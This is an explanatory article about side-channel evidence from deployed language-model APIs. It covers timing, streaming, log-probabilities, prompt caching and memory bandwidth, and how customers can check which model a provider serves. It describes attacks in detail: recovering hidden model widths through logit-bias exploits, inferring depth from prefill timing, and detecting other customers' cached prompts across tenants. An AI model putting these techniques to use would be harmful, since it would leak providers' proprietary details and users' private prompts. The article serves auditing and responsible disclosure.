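# Side-channel evidence about deployed AI systems: what timing, streaming, response fields and resource use reveal about the model being served

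## How serving a language model produces observable signals

Side-channel evidence about a deployed AI system comes from by-products of the service, rather than from the provider's own account, and helps show which model is running and on what kind of hardware. A language model is a program that continues text. Most companies use one through an API, an interface that receives a prompt from their software over the internet and returns an answer. The provider is whoever runs the API, either the model's developer or a reseller hosting someone else's model. Customers cannot look inside the provider's machines to check which model answers them, and a provider could save money by quietly serving a cheaper model under the advertised name. The by-products include the delay before an answer begins, the pace at which it arrives, the size of its packets and the electricity used to produce it, all of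 which depend partly on the model.

### The idea of a side channel

A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation that carries information the system's builders did not intend to disclose. The term comes from cryptography. The glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as characteristics an attacker could exploit.

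The classic example is a timing attack. Kocher (1996), *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, showed that an attacker can recover a secret cryptographic key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. For each message, the computer raises a known number to a secret power. A simple program works through the secret exponent bit by bit and performs an extra multiplication only where the bit is 1. The attacker sees only the total time for each message, but an attacker who knows the algorithm can guess the next bit, calculate how long the steps up to that point should have taken, and subtract that from the total. The leftover times vary less from message to message if the guess is right than if it is wrong.

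On the 120-MHz Pentium that Kocher used, the whole operation averaged about 420 milliseconds (ms), with a standard deviation of only 0.235 ms, under a tenth of one percent of the average. With 250 timings per comparison, the variance test still ranked the right guess above a wrong one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials. The number of timings needed grows roughly as the square of the noise. If 1,000 timings break a system whose timing has a standard deviation of 10 ms, adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second would raise the number needed to about 10 million.

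Someone timing a language model is in much the same position as Kocher's attacker. Both measure a total time and try to infer how long each part of the computation took, using some knowledge of the algorithm and many repeated measurements. The person timing a language model is trying to identify the model rather than recover a key, faces far more noise, and usually has only a general idea of the code.

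### From the prompt to the first token

A language model works on tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next (Mitzenmacher and Shahout, 2025, *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs*). Many APIs stream the answer, sending tokens as they are generated rather than waiting for the full text.

A streamed request first crosses the network. The time this takes depends on distance and route and carries no information about the model, though anyone along the path can see when the request passed and roughly how long it was. The request then reaches the serving stack, which is the hardware, inference software, scheduler, cache and network layer that turn it into a response. The stack first checks the customer's credentials, may run a safety filter, and splits the text into tokens. In *Benchmarking Terminology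 for Large Language Model Serving*, a working draft that is not yet a standard, Gaikwad (2026) distinguishes the "model engine" from the "application gateway" around it and warns against comparing measurements taken at one boundary with those taken at the other. A customer's measurements always include the gateway as well as the engine.

The request then waits in a queue. The wait is close to zero under light load, but Gaikwad notes that under heavy load it can account for most of the delay before the first token. Other people's traffic causes the wait, and the customer sees no output during it.

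When the scheduler picks up the request, the model processes the whole prompt in a stage called prefill. For each token it computes sets of numbers known as keys and values, which later steps use to relate new text to what came before. The software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. Prefill handles all the prompt's tokens in parallel through large matrix multiplications, so its speed is limited by the chip's arithmetic speed, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). On the same chip, prefill takes longer for a bigger model or a longer prompt. Gaikwad calls the growth with prompt length approximately linear, while Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, call it quadratic and put the computation for a 32,000-token prompt at four times that for 16,000. These accounts can both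 be right for different prompt lengths, because the work of relating every token to every other grows with the square of the length, while the rest grows in proportion to length and makes up most of the computation on short prompts.

Prefill ends by producing the first output token, whose arrival is the first thing the customer can time. The time to first token (TTFT) runs from sending the request to receiving that token. NVIDIA and Gaikwad include network latency in TTFT, whereas Agrawal and colleagues start the clock when the request reaches the server, so a provider's published figure and a customer's measurement can differ even when both are correct. Some systems also send an empty message before any text, and a client that doesn't skip it will time that message instead of the first token.

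### From the first token to the usage record

After prefill, the model enters the decode phase and produces the remaining tokens one at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the key-value cache for the conversation so far and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, from memory. The chip does little arithmetic with each number it reads, so memory speed limits how fast it can produce tokens, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle.

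Providers fill that idle capacity by batching requests from several users, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which decoding for a single request used 5–10% of a processor's effective capacity and large batches used 80–90%. Modern systems use continuous batching, in which a request can join or leave the batch at any step without waiting for the others to finish.

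Batching makes a model harder to measure from outside, because the timing of one user's output also depends on other users' requests. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes how larger batches and longer sequences both lengthen each decode step. Conversations in a batch share the model's weights, but each has its own key-value cache, which the chip must read separately, so each added conversation still adds time. The inter-token time, the gap between the arrival of one output token and the next, therefore reflects the model, the hardware and the other requests in the batch. If the batch runs short of memory, the scheduler may also interrupt a running request, put it back in the queue and restart its prefill later, and the customer sees the stream stall mid-answer.

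The tokens then travel back to the client as packets, and the network adds its own timing distortions. It may carry several tokens in one packet, and the client then records a gap of almost zero followed by a long one. Gaikwad uses different terms for the interval at which the server emits tokens and the interval at which the client receives them, and the distinction matters whenever someone interprets small timing patterns in a stream. Encryption hides the text in these packets, but an observer can still see when they pass and, unless the provider adds padding, how long they are.

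Many APIs end the stream with a usage record, which lists how many tokens the prompt and the answer contained. The server gets these counts from its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Different models use different tokenizers, so the same sentence can yield different counts. Unlike the delays that precede it, the usage record is something the provider chooses to send.

### One request in numbers

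Suppose a customer sends a prompt and receives a 201-token answer. The network takes 40 ms in each direction. The request waits 150 ms in the queue, prefill takes 350 ms, and each of the 200 tokens after the first takes 50 ms. These figures are illustrative but fall within the targets that Lian and colleagues give for chat services in production, which are 500 ms to 2 seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 ms for each later one.

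The first token reaches the customer after 80 + 150 + 350 = 580 ms, and the last after 580 + 200 × 50 = 10,580 ms. The customer records a 580 ms wait for the first token and an average gap of 50 ms between tokens. The table compares this service, A, with two others that would have produced the same measurements.

| Time in ms | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, both directions | 80 | 80 | 80 |
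| Queue | 150 | 0 | 400 |
| Prefill | 350 | 500 | 100 |
| **Client sees: first token** | **580** | **580** | **580** |
| Decode, 200 further tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Client sees: last token** | **10,580** | **10,580** | **10,580** |

Service B could be a large model on an idle machine and Service C a much smaller one on a busy machine. The decode row doesn't distinguish these cases either, since a large model in a small batch and a small model in a large batch can both take 50 ms per token. The customer can estimate the network's share by timing the exchange that opens the connection, then subtract it. The remaining 500 ms is queue and prefill time combined.

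Dividing a request's latency into stages takes deliberate work even inside the provider's own software. vLLM's *Metrics*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source inference engine, explains that the engine records when each request entered the queue, when the scheduler first ran it, and when new tokens came out. The developers had considered calculating the intervals in the front end, which handles communication with customers, but the front end doesn't have access to the queueing and scheduling events, and an outside customer has even less information.

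The way models are deployed can affect their response times enough to change which ones are fastest. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search*, timed six openly available models on a Mac Studio desktop computer and on a server with two NVIDIA A100 processors. They measured the time from just before sending each request to the arrival of the first token and to the end of the stream. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the server was 10.6 times as fast as the Mac for one model but only 1.2 times as fast for another. Among the models with complete measurements on the Mac, two Qwen models were the fastest, at about 65 seconds. On the server they took about 47 seconds, slower than Gemma-4-26B-A4B at 19 and GLM-4.7-Flash at 33. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut ran each prompt length only once, and the two platforms used different inference software and differently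 compressed weights, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the chips. However, an API customer also sees only the combined effect of these factors, and the results suggest that model speeds measured on one deployment are a poor guide to speeds on another.

### Who can measure what

An API customer can choose the prompt, time the reply, read every field in it, and repeat the test thousands of times at different hours. Choosing the prompt is especially useful because the customer can keep it fixed and attribute differences between replies to the service. However, the customer can only measure replies after they have passed through the provider's gateway and the network.

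An eavesdropper on the network, such as the operator of an office Wi-Fi network, can see the timing, direction and length of encrypted packets. The eavesdropper cannot read the response fields and normally does not know the prompt or the answer.

Another tenant of the same system is a customer whose requests share hardware or stored data with other customers' requests. Tenants can observe each other most clearly through the prompt cache. Serving software can keep the key-value cache from earlier prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins the same way, skipping that part of prefill. Where customers share one such cache, a tenant can send a guessed beginning of a prompt and infer from a quick first token that somebody else sent it recently. The difference is large enough to notice. Lian and colleagues cite benchmarks in which a 50% hit rate on shared prefixes cut time to first token (TTFT)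 by 78%. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) discusses the limits of hiding these cross-tenant hits. Apart from how the provider shares its cache, a tenant learns little about the model itself that an ordinary customer could not.

Someone with access to the machine or its power supply can observe signals without going through the network. A data-centre operator can record power draw. Someone with a probe may pick up electromagnetic emissions, and someone with an account on the same computer may detect the traces that a program leaves in the processor's caches. *Shape and Substance* (2026), a paper on attacks against vision-language models that run on local machines, cites earlier work on learning a neural network's architecture from shared processor resources. Customers who want to know which model they are paying for seldom have this kind of access.

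### Evidence about models and evidence about conversations

Most published work on these signals examines what an outsider can learn about users' conversations rather than about the model being served. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) sorts the known attacks on chatbots into those that exploit inference timing, cache timing, or the timing and length of packets, and treats them all as privacy risks. The reference list of *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) shows the same focus, with titles such as *I Know What You Asked*.

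In these attacks, the eavesdropper typically knows or assumes which model is running and tries to infer the text. The same signals can help a customer who already knows the text check whether the model has been substituted. One such signal comes from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast "draft" model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in a single step. *Beyond Data Privacy* explains that the number of accepted tokens depends on how predictable the text is, so the rhythm of the stream leaks something about the conversation. A customer who sends the same prompt every day removes most of that variation, so a lasting change in rhythm points towards a change in the draft model, the main model or the serving software. An attack that guesses the topic of a chat nine times in ten may be better at telling two models apart, or useless for it, so its accuracy at that task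 has to be tested separately.

### What the provider declares, what it can alter, and what physics limits

A signal is stronger evidence when the provider could not easily have changed it. Providers declare some signals directly, such as the model name in a response and the token counts in a usage record. Software fills in these fields, and a provider could falsify them with almost no effort. Customers can still find errors and inconsistencies in them, and when the provider is honest, they are the quickest source of information.

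Most signals are unintentional, but the provider could alter them. The server can delay the first token, release later tokens at a steady rate, pad packets to a uniform length or stop sharing its prompt cache. Each measure slows responses or uses more bandwidth or hardware. The common claim that providers do not control side-channel information is therefore mostly wrong. Providers usually have not bothered to control it, but they could start, so the signals are less reliable as evidence than they would be if providers could not alter them.

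Physical limits are another matter. In ordinary decoding for a single request, a conventional model cannot produce tokens faster than its weights come out of memory:

minimum time per token ≈ size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth

Lian and colleagues calculate the minimum time per token for a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. The weights take up 14 gigabytes, and an A100 processor reads 2,039 gigabytes a second, so reading all the weights once for each token takes about 7 ms, which limits the speed to about 145 tokens a second. No software setting can make that chip read the same weights faster. The calculation sets only a maximum speed, since a provider can always slow a small model to the pace of a large one. The limit also depends on the hardware and how the weights are stored, so a provider can change it by compressing the weights or spreading them over several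 chips while keeping the same model name.

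## What the delay before the first token reveals

The amount of arithmetic a model does during prefill depends on the prompt's length and the model's dimensions, so a customer can estimate those dimensions by timing prompts of different lengths. The delay also shrinks when the provider reuses stored work from an earlier prompt. Researchers have used this to find out which providers share this stored work between customers and, in one case, what type of model a company was running.

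### Why prefill time depends on the model's dimensions

Nearly all language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token of the prompt and produces an updated list of the same length. That length is the model's hidden dimension, or width, d, and the number of layers is its depth, L. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, has a width of 4,096 and a depth of 32.

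A layer does two main kinds of work on a prompt of ℓ tokens. It multiplies each token's list by matrices of weights whose size is proportional to d², so this work grows as ℓd². It also compares the tokens with one another, a step called attention. There are about ℓ² pairs of tokens, and each comparison takes a number of operations proportional to d, so attention grows as ℓ²d. For a standard layer with 12d² weights, the total is roughly

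operations per layer ≈ 24ℓd² + 4ℓ²d

and the whole model needs L times as many. The two terms are equal when ℓ = 6d, which is about 24,600 tokens for a model with a width of 4,096. Prefill time is therefore roughly linear in prompt length well below that point and roughly quadratic well above it, where attention dominates.

A customer who measures how steeply the delay rises on very long prompts can estimate the product of the model's depth and width, L × d, but not either factor alone, because a deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one can slow down at the same rate. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-phase method, NightVision, that separates them. It first estimates the width from log-probabilities, which some APIs return alongside the text, and then uses timing to find the depth.

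### Why log-probabilities reveal the width

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. To compute the logits, the model multiplies the last layer's list of d numbers, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The models that Ellis and colleagues tested have vocabularies of about 49,000 to 248,000 tokens and widths of at most 4,096. The logits therefore cannot vary independently, because tens of thousands of them depend on a few thousand numbers.

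Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. The first two logits are the two numbers in the model's hidden vector h, and the third is their sum. An outsider who never sees h can collect the logits for many prompts, notice that the third is always the sum of the other two, and conclude that the width is 2.

The general argument uses the rank of a matrix, which is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a combination of the others. If the outsider makes the logits from n prompts the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden lists. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, and W has only d columns, so the rank of Q is at most d. In practice, the rank nearly always equals d once n is larger than d.

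APIs usually return log-probabilities instead of logits, but this makes little difference. The log-probability of token i is

log p_i = z_i − log Σ exp(z_j)

and the subtracted term is the same for every token under a given prompt. It can raise the rank by at most one. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, remove it by subtracting each prompt's average log-probability.

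Rounding causes more trouble because computers store these numbers with limited precision, and the small errors make every column look slightly independent of the rest. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the data varies along each independent direction. The values fall sharply after the d-th because the remaining ones reflect only rounding error. On five of six open models, the position of this drop gave the width to within one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but came out at 757 because it uses only 757 distinct directions at its normal precision.

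### The 2024 attacks and the restrictions that followed

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it also let users add a number to the logit of any token they chose, a setting called logit bias. Together these were enough. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token R that would normally come first. The API then returns log-probabilities y for all five, and for each biased token i

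z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

so every request reveals four more logits relative to R. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one full list takes about 25,000 requests. An attacker who wants only the width can use a subset of the vocabulary, provided it contains more than d tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. They also recovered the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800, but withheld those widths at OpenAI's request. OpenAI confirmed that all five were exactly right. Finlayson and colleagues, working independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

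The attack depends more on the logit bias than on the number of log-probabilities returned. If an API reveals only the top token's log-probability, the attacker can lower another token's logit by 1 and calculate that token's probability from how much the top token's log-probability rises. If the API returns no log-probabilities, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model starts to choose it. The bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the top token's. The best version of this search took 3.7 requests per logit.

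OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. A user reported in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that, from 3 March 2024, logit bias still affected which token was chosen but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about 4 March.

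An OpenAI help page still documents logit bias, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the top 20 logits as information a user could get from a standard API. Ellis and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they write that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the chosen token and no longer accept a logit bias. Where a bias still affects which token the model chooses, the slower search without log-probabilities remains possible in principle.

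Providers can also tamper with the evidence. Carlini and colleagues added columns to GPT-2 Small's final matrix and fed them random noise, which made a model of width 768 look 1,024 wide without materially changing its predictions. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes small changes to the logits that would prevent anyone from estimating the rank. A width recovered from an API is therefore good evidence if the provider is honest, but much weaker evidence if the provider has prepared for the test.

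### Estimating the width from one log-probability at a time

NightVision works with the restricted kind of API, which reveals one log-probability for each token the model produces. The attacker sends each of many prompts repeatedly at a high temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often and so reveals the log-probabilities of more tokens. The attacker then discards the prompts and tokens with the most missing values, keeping only tokens that appeared under every remaining prompt. Ellis and colleagues call these tokens the common set. The log-probabilities of these tokens form a complete matrix, and the rank argument applies to it as before.

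The common set has to contain more than d tokens, so the prompts must make the model spread its probability across many possible next tokens. Ellis and colleagues search for such prompts by trying random strings of five characters drawn from scripts and symbols such as Arabic, Braille and emoji. For one of these prompts, the 100 most likely tokens held only 14% of the probability at the higher temperature, compared with 34% for a more ordinary prompt.

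Even with good prompts, the number of requests is very large, because a token counts only if it appears under all the prompts. Ellis and colleagues derive a bound on the samples needed in the ideal case, where every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a width of 4,096 and 20,000 prompts, the bound is about 875,000 samples per prompt. Their largest runs used 20,000 prompts with a million samples each, a total of 20 billion requests, which would take about 230 days at a thousand requests a second.

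The resulting matrix is also noisier than the one in the 2024 attacks. Its spectrum declines smoothly rather than dropping sharply as the earlier ones did, so the software has to look for a bend in the curve. It then rounds the estimated width up to a multiple of 128, because model designers nearly always choose such widths.

Across 32 open models, the width estimate was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. Some of the worst errors, between 49% and 64%, came from models in the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the largest run placed the bend between 1,655 and 3,077, well below the true width of 4,096. The sample was probably still too small, in which case the method can only give a lower bound.

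Reaching a reasonable estimate took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. Ellis and colleagues put this at 12 to 190 times the cost of the logit-bias attack. That range covers only the 23 model configurations where the error fell to 30% or less, so it leaves out the hardest cases.

### Estimating the depth from the delay

The timing phase is far cheaper. Ellis and colleagues set aside 10 million tokens for it, because further measurements hardly improved the results for larger models. They send long prompts, ask for a single output token, and describe the delay as

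T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

The constant α covers delays that don't depend on the length of the prompt, such as network latency. The constant β reflects how fast the chip and software run the attention step. The method fits both constants to open models of known width and depth, then times the target model and solves for L.

The following example uses invented timings. A reference model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 takes 2.4 seconds longer on a prompt of 32,000 tokens than on one of 16,000. The target has an estimated width of 5,120 and takes 5.0 seconds longer. Subtracting the shorter time from the longer one removes α, and dividing the target's difference by the reference model's removes β and the prompt lengths:

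L ≈ 32 × (5.0 ÷ 2.4) × (4,096 ÷ 5,120) ≈ 53

To get from there to a parameter count, Ellis and colleagues assume that the target has the same proportions as a Llama model. With a vocabulary of V tokens, and leaving out a negligible term, their formula becomes

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

The first term is the number of parameters in the matrices that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back into logits, and the second is the number in the layers. The formula gives 8.0 billion parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, which is correct, and about 19 billion for the invented target, which has a vocabulary of 128,000.

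An error in the estimated width carries over into the depth and the parameter count. The timing fixes only the product of width and depth, so if the width estimate is 23% too low, the depth estimate comes out 30% too high. The parameter count depends on Ld², so the two errors partly cancel and the total comes out about 23% too low.

### Does attention really dominate?

The timing formula leaves out the work done with the weight matrices, which is safe only if the prompts are much longer than 6d tokens. The prompts in the worked example, at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, are not, because 6d is about 24,600 for the reference model and 30,700 for the target. According to the fuller formula for operations per layer, the weight matrices would account for 34% of the reference model's slowdown and 39% of the target's.

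Including that work lowers the estimated depth from 53 to 49. The correction is small because the omission affects both models, and it would be zero if they had the same width and kind of layer. The correction grows when the reference models are much narrower or wider than the target.

On real chips, attention starts to dominate at somewhat shorter prompt lengths because it runs less efficiently than the large matrix multiplications. Ellis and colleagues estimate that attention achieves about 60% of the throughput of those multiplications, which lowers the crossover for Llama-3.1-8B from about 26,600 tokens to 16,000. For each model, they timed 24 prompt lengths around the crossover and discarded 12 to limit the fit to the range where attention dominates. They chose the lengths using details of each model's layers, which someone investigating a secret model would have to guess.

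Two of IBM's Granite models could accept only 4,096 tokens, too few to reach that range, and their depth estimates were among the worst. A provider that limits prompt length would create the same problem for anyone trying this method on its service.

Hardware matters more than any of this. If the target in the worked example ran on a chip twice as fast as the reference model's, its slowdown would be 2.5 seconds, and the estimated depth would fall from 53 layers to 27. Spreading the model over several chips would have a similar effect.

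Ellis and colleagues propose a correction for this. The attacker times a group of other models on the target's platform, compares their average slowdown with that of the known models on the reference platform, and scales the result by the ratio. When they tried it between NVIDIA H200 and A100 processors, the average error stayed at about 50%. The correction works only if the attacker can time other models on the target's platform and the two groups have similar depths. It would also fail if the provider ran its large models on more chips than its small ones.

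Ellis and colleagues ran all their timing tests on single processors that handled one request at a time, not on a commercial API, where queues and other customers' requests would add noise. Repeated measurements can average out random delays, but not a delay that grows with prompt length for some unrelated reason, such as a scheduler that gives long prompts lower priority.

### How accurate the estimates are

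The 32 test models ranged from 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Ellis and colleagues report more than one set of average errors for them, because the sets cover different models and use different inputs.

| Average error | Width | Depth | Parameters | Models | Width used in the timing phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | 23% | about 53% | about 53% | all 32 for width; 3 billion parameters and above for the rest | the true value |
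| Both phases together | about 40% | about 25% | about 65% | larger models, up to 30 billion parameters | the estimate |

The higher width error in the bottom row makes sense, since that row leaves out the small models, which are narrower and need fewer samples. Oddly, the depth error is lower with an estimated width than with the true one, and Ellis and colleagues do not explain why. The averages may cover different models. An underestimated width would also raise the depth estimate, which would cancel some of the error if the timing formula tended to give too few layers. An outsider would have to run both phases, so the bottom row is the better guide to what an attack on a secret model could achieve.

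Accuracy varied widely between models. With the true width supplied, the method estimated depth to within 16% and parameter count to within 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, and to within 35% and 30% for Qwen3-8B. Errors were often over 100% for models below 3 billion parameters, probably because their prefill is too quick to account for most of the delay.

The results for mixture-of-experts models need particular care. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Ellis and colleagues report an average width error of 9% for these models, much better than for ordinary models, and include them in their charts of depth and parameter count. Yet they write in their conclusion that they have not tested the timing estimates on mixture-of-experts "deployments". They seem to mean that they timed these models on a single processor but not as a provider would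 run them, with the experts spread across many chips.

A more basic difficulty with counting parameters is that timing long prompts measures attention, while most of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters are in its experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, a width of 2,048 and 30.5 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3.4 billion for each token. With the default Llama proportions, the formula gives 3.2 billion even when the width and depth are correct. Ellis and colleagues took the correct proportions from each model's published specifications where they could, but these aren't available for a secret model.

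The Qwen 3.5 models needed a separate fit because some of their layers replace ordinary attention with a mechanism whose computation grows in proportion to ℓ, so only the remaining layers add to the ℓ² term. Applying the general formula to such a model would undercount its layers. The attacker therefore has to know what kind of attention the target uses, which providers often keep secret.

NightVision can give a rough idea of an unknown model's size, but it is a poor way to check whether a model is the one the provider names, because different models can have the same dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, from the research institute AI2, both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so even perfect measurements of layer count and width would not distinguish them. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers but differ in width. If a provider substituted the smaller for the larger, the slope of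 the delay would change by a factor of 1.6, and a customer with a reliable reference measurement of the larger model on the same hardware might notice.

### How prompt caching changes the delay

Ellis and colleagues built their long prompts by repeating a fixed passage and timed 100 requests at each length. A customer who did this on a commercial service might measure the provider's prompt cache instead of a full prefill, because a prompt that begins the same way as a stored one produces a cache hit. To avoid hits, the customer has to begin every test prompt differently.

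Virtually all chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which the keys and values computed for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. They can be reused because those for the first thousand tokens, for example, are the same whatever comes afterwards.

The difference in speed also lets an outsider test whether a provider uses a cache and who shares it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers this way in September and October 2024. Their prompts were 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenizers turn into 5,000 tokens. Two such prompts have practically no chance of starting with the same 15 letters, so a new prompt almost certainly misses the cache.

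To try to produce a cache hit, Gu and colleagues used a "victim" account to send a random prompt up to 25 times, then an "attacker" account to send a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. They limited each reply to one token, so that the total response time equalled the time to first token. They collected 250 attempted hits and 250 misses in random order. They first used one account for both roles, then two accounts in the same organisation, and finally accounts in different organisations, moving to the next stage only if they had found caching in the previous one.

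They compared the two groups of timings with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. For every cut-off time, the test compares the share of hits and the share of misses that arrived by then, and uses the largest gap. If 60% of the hits but only 10% of the misses arrived within 100 ms, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The test then gives a p-value, which is the probability of finding a gap at least as large as the largest one if the provider did no caching.

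Gu and colleagues reported caching only when the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, or below a stricter limit where they had run several tests, so a false alarm from chance alone is extremely unlikely. With 250 timings in each group, the 10⁻⁸ threshold requires a gap between the groups of roughly 27 percentage points or more.

### What the audit found

The audit detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), customers in different organisations shared a cache for at least one model.

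| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | all customers | 25 | 0.80 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | all customers | 5 | 0.84 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | all customers | 1 | 0.77 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | all customers | 5 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | all customers | 25 | 0.78 |
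| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | all customers | 1 | 0.90 |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | all customers | 1 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | one organisation | 1 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | one organisation | 1 | 0.79 |

An average precision of 1 means that response time separates attempted hits from misses perfectly, and about 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The figures use times measured by the customer, except for Replicate, where Gu and colleagues used times reported by the server. At Replicate, every attempted hit came back faster than every miss. Where the victim had to send the prompt 25 times, the provider may have been randomly distributing requests among several servers, each with its own cache.

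A positive result from the timing audit is strong evidence of caching, but a negative one may only mean that the time saved was too small to detect. Anthropic and OpenAI both stated in their documentation that customers in the same organisation shared a cache for their chat models, and the audit detected this sharing. DeepSeek's API reported how many tokens came from its prompt cache. Gu and colleagues used those counts to confirm that they were producing cache hits, but found no significant difference in response times.

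Detection of cache hits worked well with prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and fell towards chance as prompts became shorter. Among the Llama models on Fireworks, Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and how easily they could detect hits, so the strength of the caching effect does not indicate a model's size.

A full audit with 25 victim requests per prompt used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 at the chat models' prices. NightVision needs a median of 4 × 10¹¹ tokens to estimate a width, which would cost between $20,000 and $100,000 at the same prices.

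### What caching revealed about an OpenAI embedding model

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers that software can use to compare meanings. The two main types of embedding model are decoder-only models, which are built like chat models, and encoders, in which every token draws on all the others, including later ones. OpenAI had not disclosed which type its model was.

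In an encoder, changing the end of a text changes the keys and values for its beginning, so the server cannot reuse them. Gu and colleagues found cache hits for prompts that began the same way but ended differently. They also checked that the returned embedding changed with the ending, which ruled out a stored answer. The model must therefore be decoder-only if it is a transformer.

This conclusion is narrower than NightVision's estimates but much better supported. It doesn't require knowing the chip, the load or the number of layers, because it depends only on whether prefix caching occurs. The absence of prefix caching doesn't identify the architecture, however, since the model could be an encoder or a decoder whose provider has switched the cache off.

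The fast replies also differed from the slow ones in content. In one series of 25 identical requests, six replies took 32 to 39 ms, and most others took 76 to 127 ms. The embeddings in the fast replies differed from the usual one by about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in each number. Gu and colleagues suggest that the server may store cached keys and values at lower precision. Some of the slower replies contained other small variations, which may have come from different types of processor. Replies to the same prompt can therefore differ slightly in their numbers even when the model hasn't changed, which matters to anyone who uses returned numbers such as log-probabilities to detect a change over time.

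### What providers have changed

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the shared cache for its embedding model before the paper appeared.

These changes protect customers from one another but do not necessarily hide information about the model. The inference about the embedding model still works when each customer has a separate cache, because it needs only cache hits on the customer's own earlier prompts. To prevent it, a provider would have to turn caching off or delay hits until they took as long as misses.

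## What generation speed reveals about model size

A customer can time how quickly tokens arrive after the first one. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, so a fast stream sets an upper limit on how many bytes of weights the service reads per token. Inferring the model's size from that limit is harder, because a provider can store the weights in fewer bytes, read only some of them, use faster memory, or produce several tokens per read.

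### How memory bandwidth limits speed

The chip has to read the weights again for every token because there are too many to keep in its cache, the small, fast memory beside its arithmetic units. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) notes that one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes up about 1.75 gigabytes (GB), while a processor has about 0.05 GB of cache. In ordinary decoding, the chip also cannot use one reading for two tokens of the same answer, because computing the second token requires the first.

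Erdil, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, gives a formula for a model on one chip with short prompts:

token latency = max(pN ÷ B, 2Nb ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, so the first term is the time needed to read all the weights once. The second term is the time needed for the arithmetic, with two operations per parameter for each request, where b is the number of requests in the batch and C is the number of operations the chip can do per second. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the generation speed.

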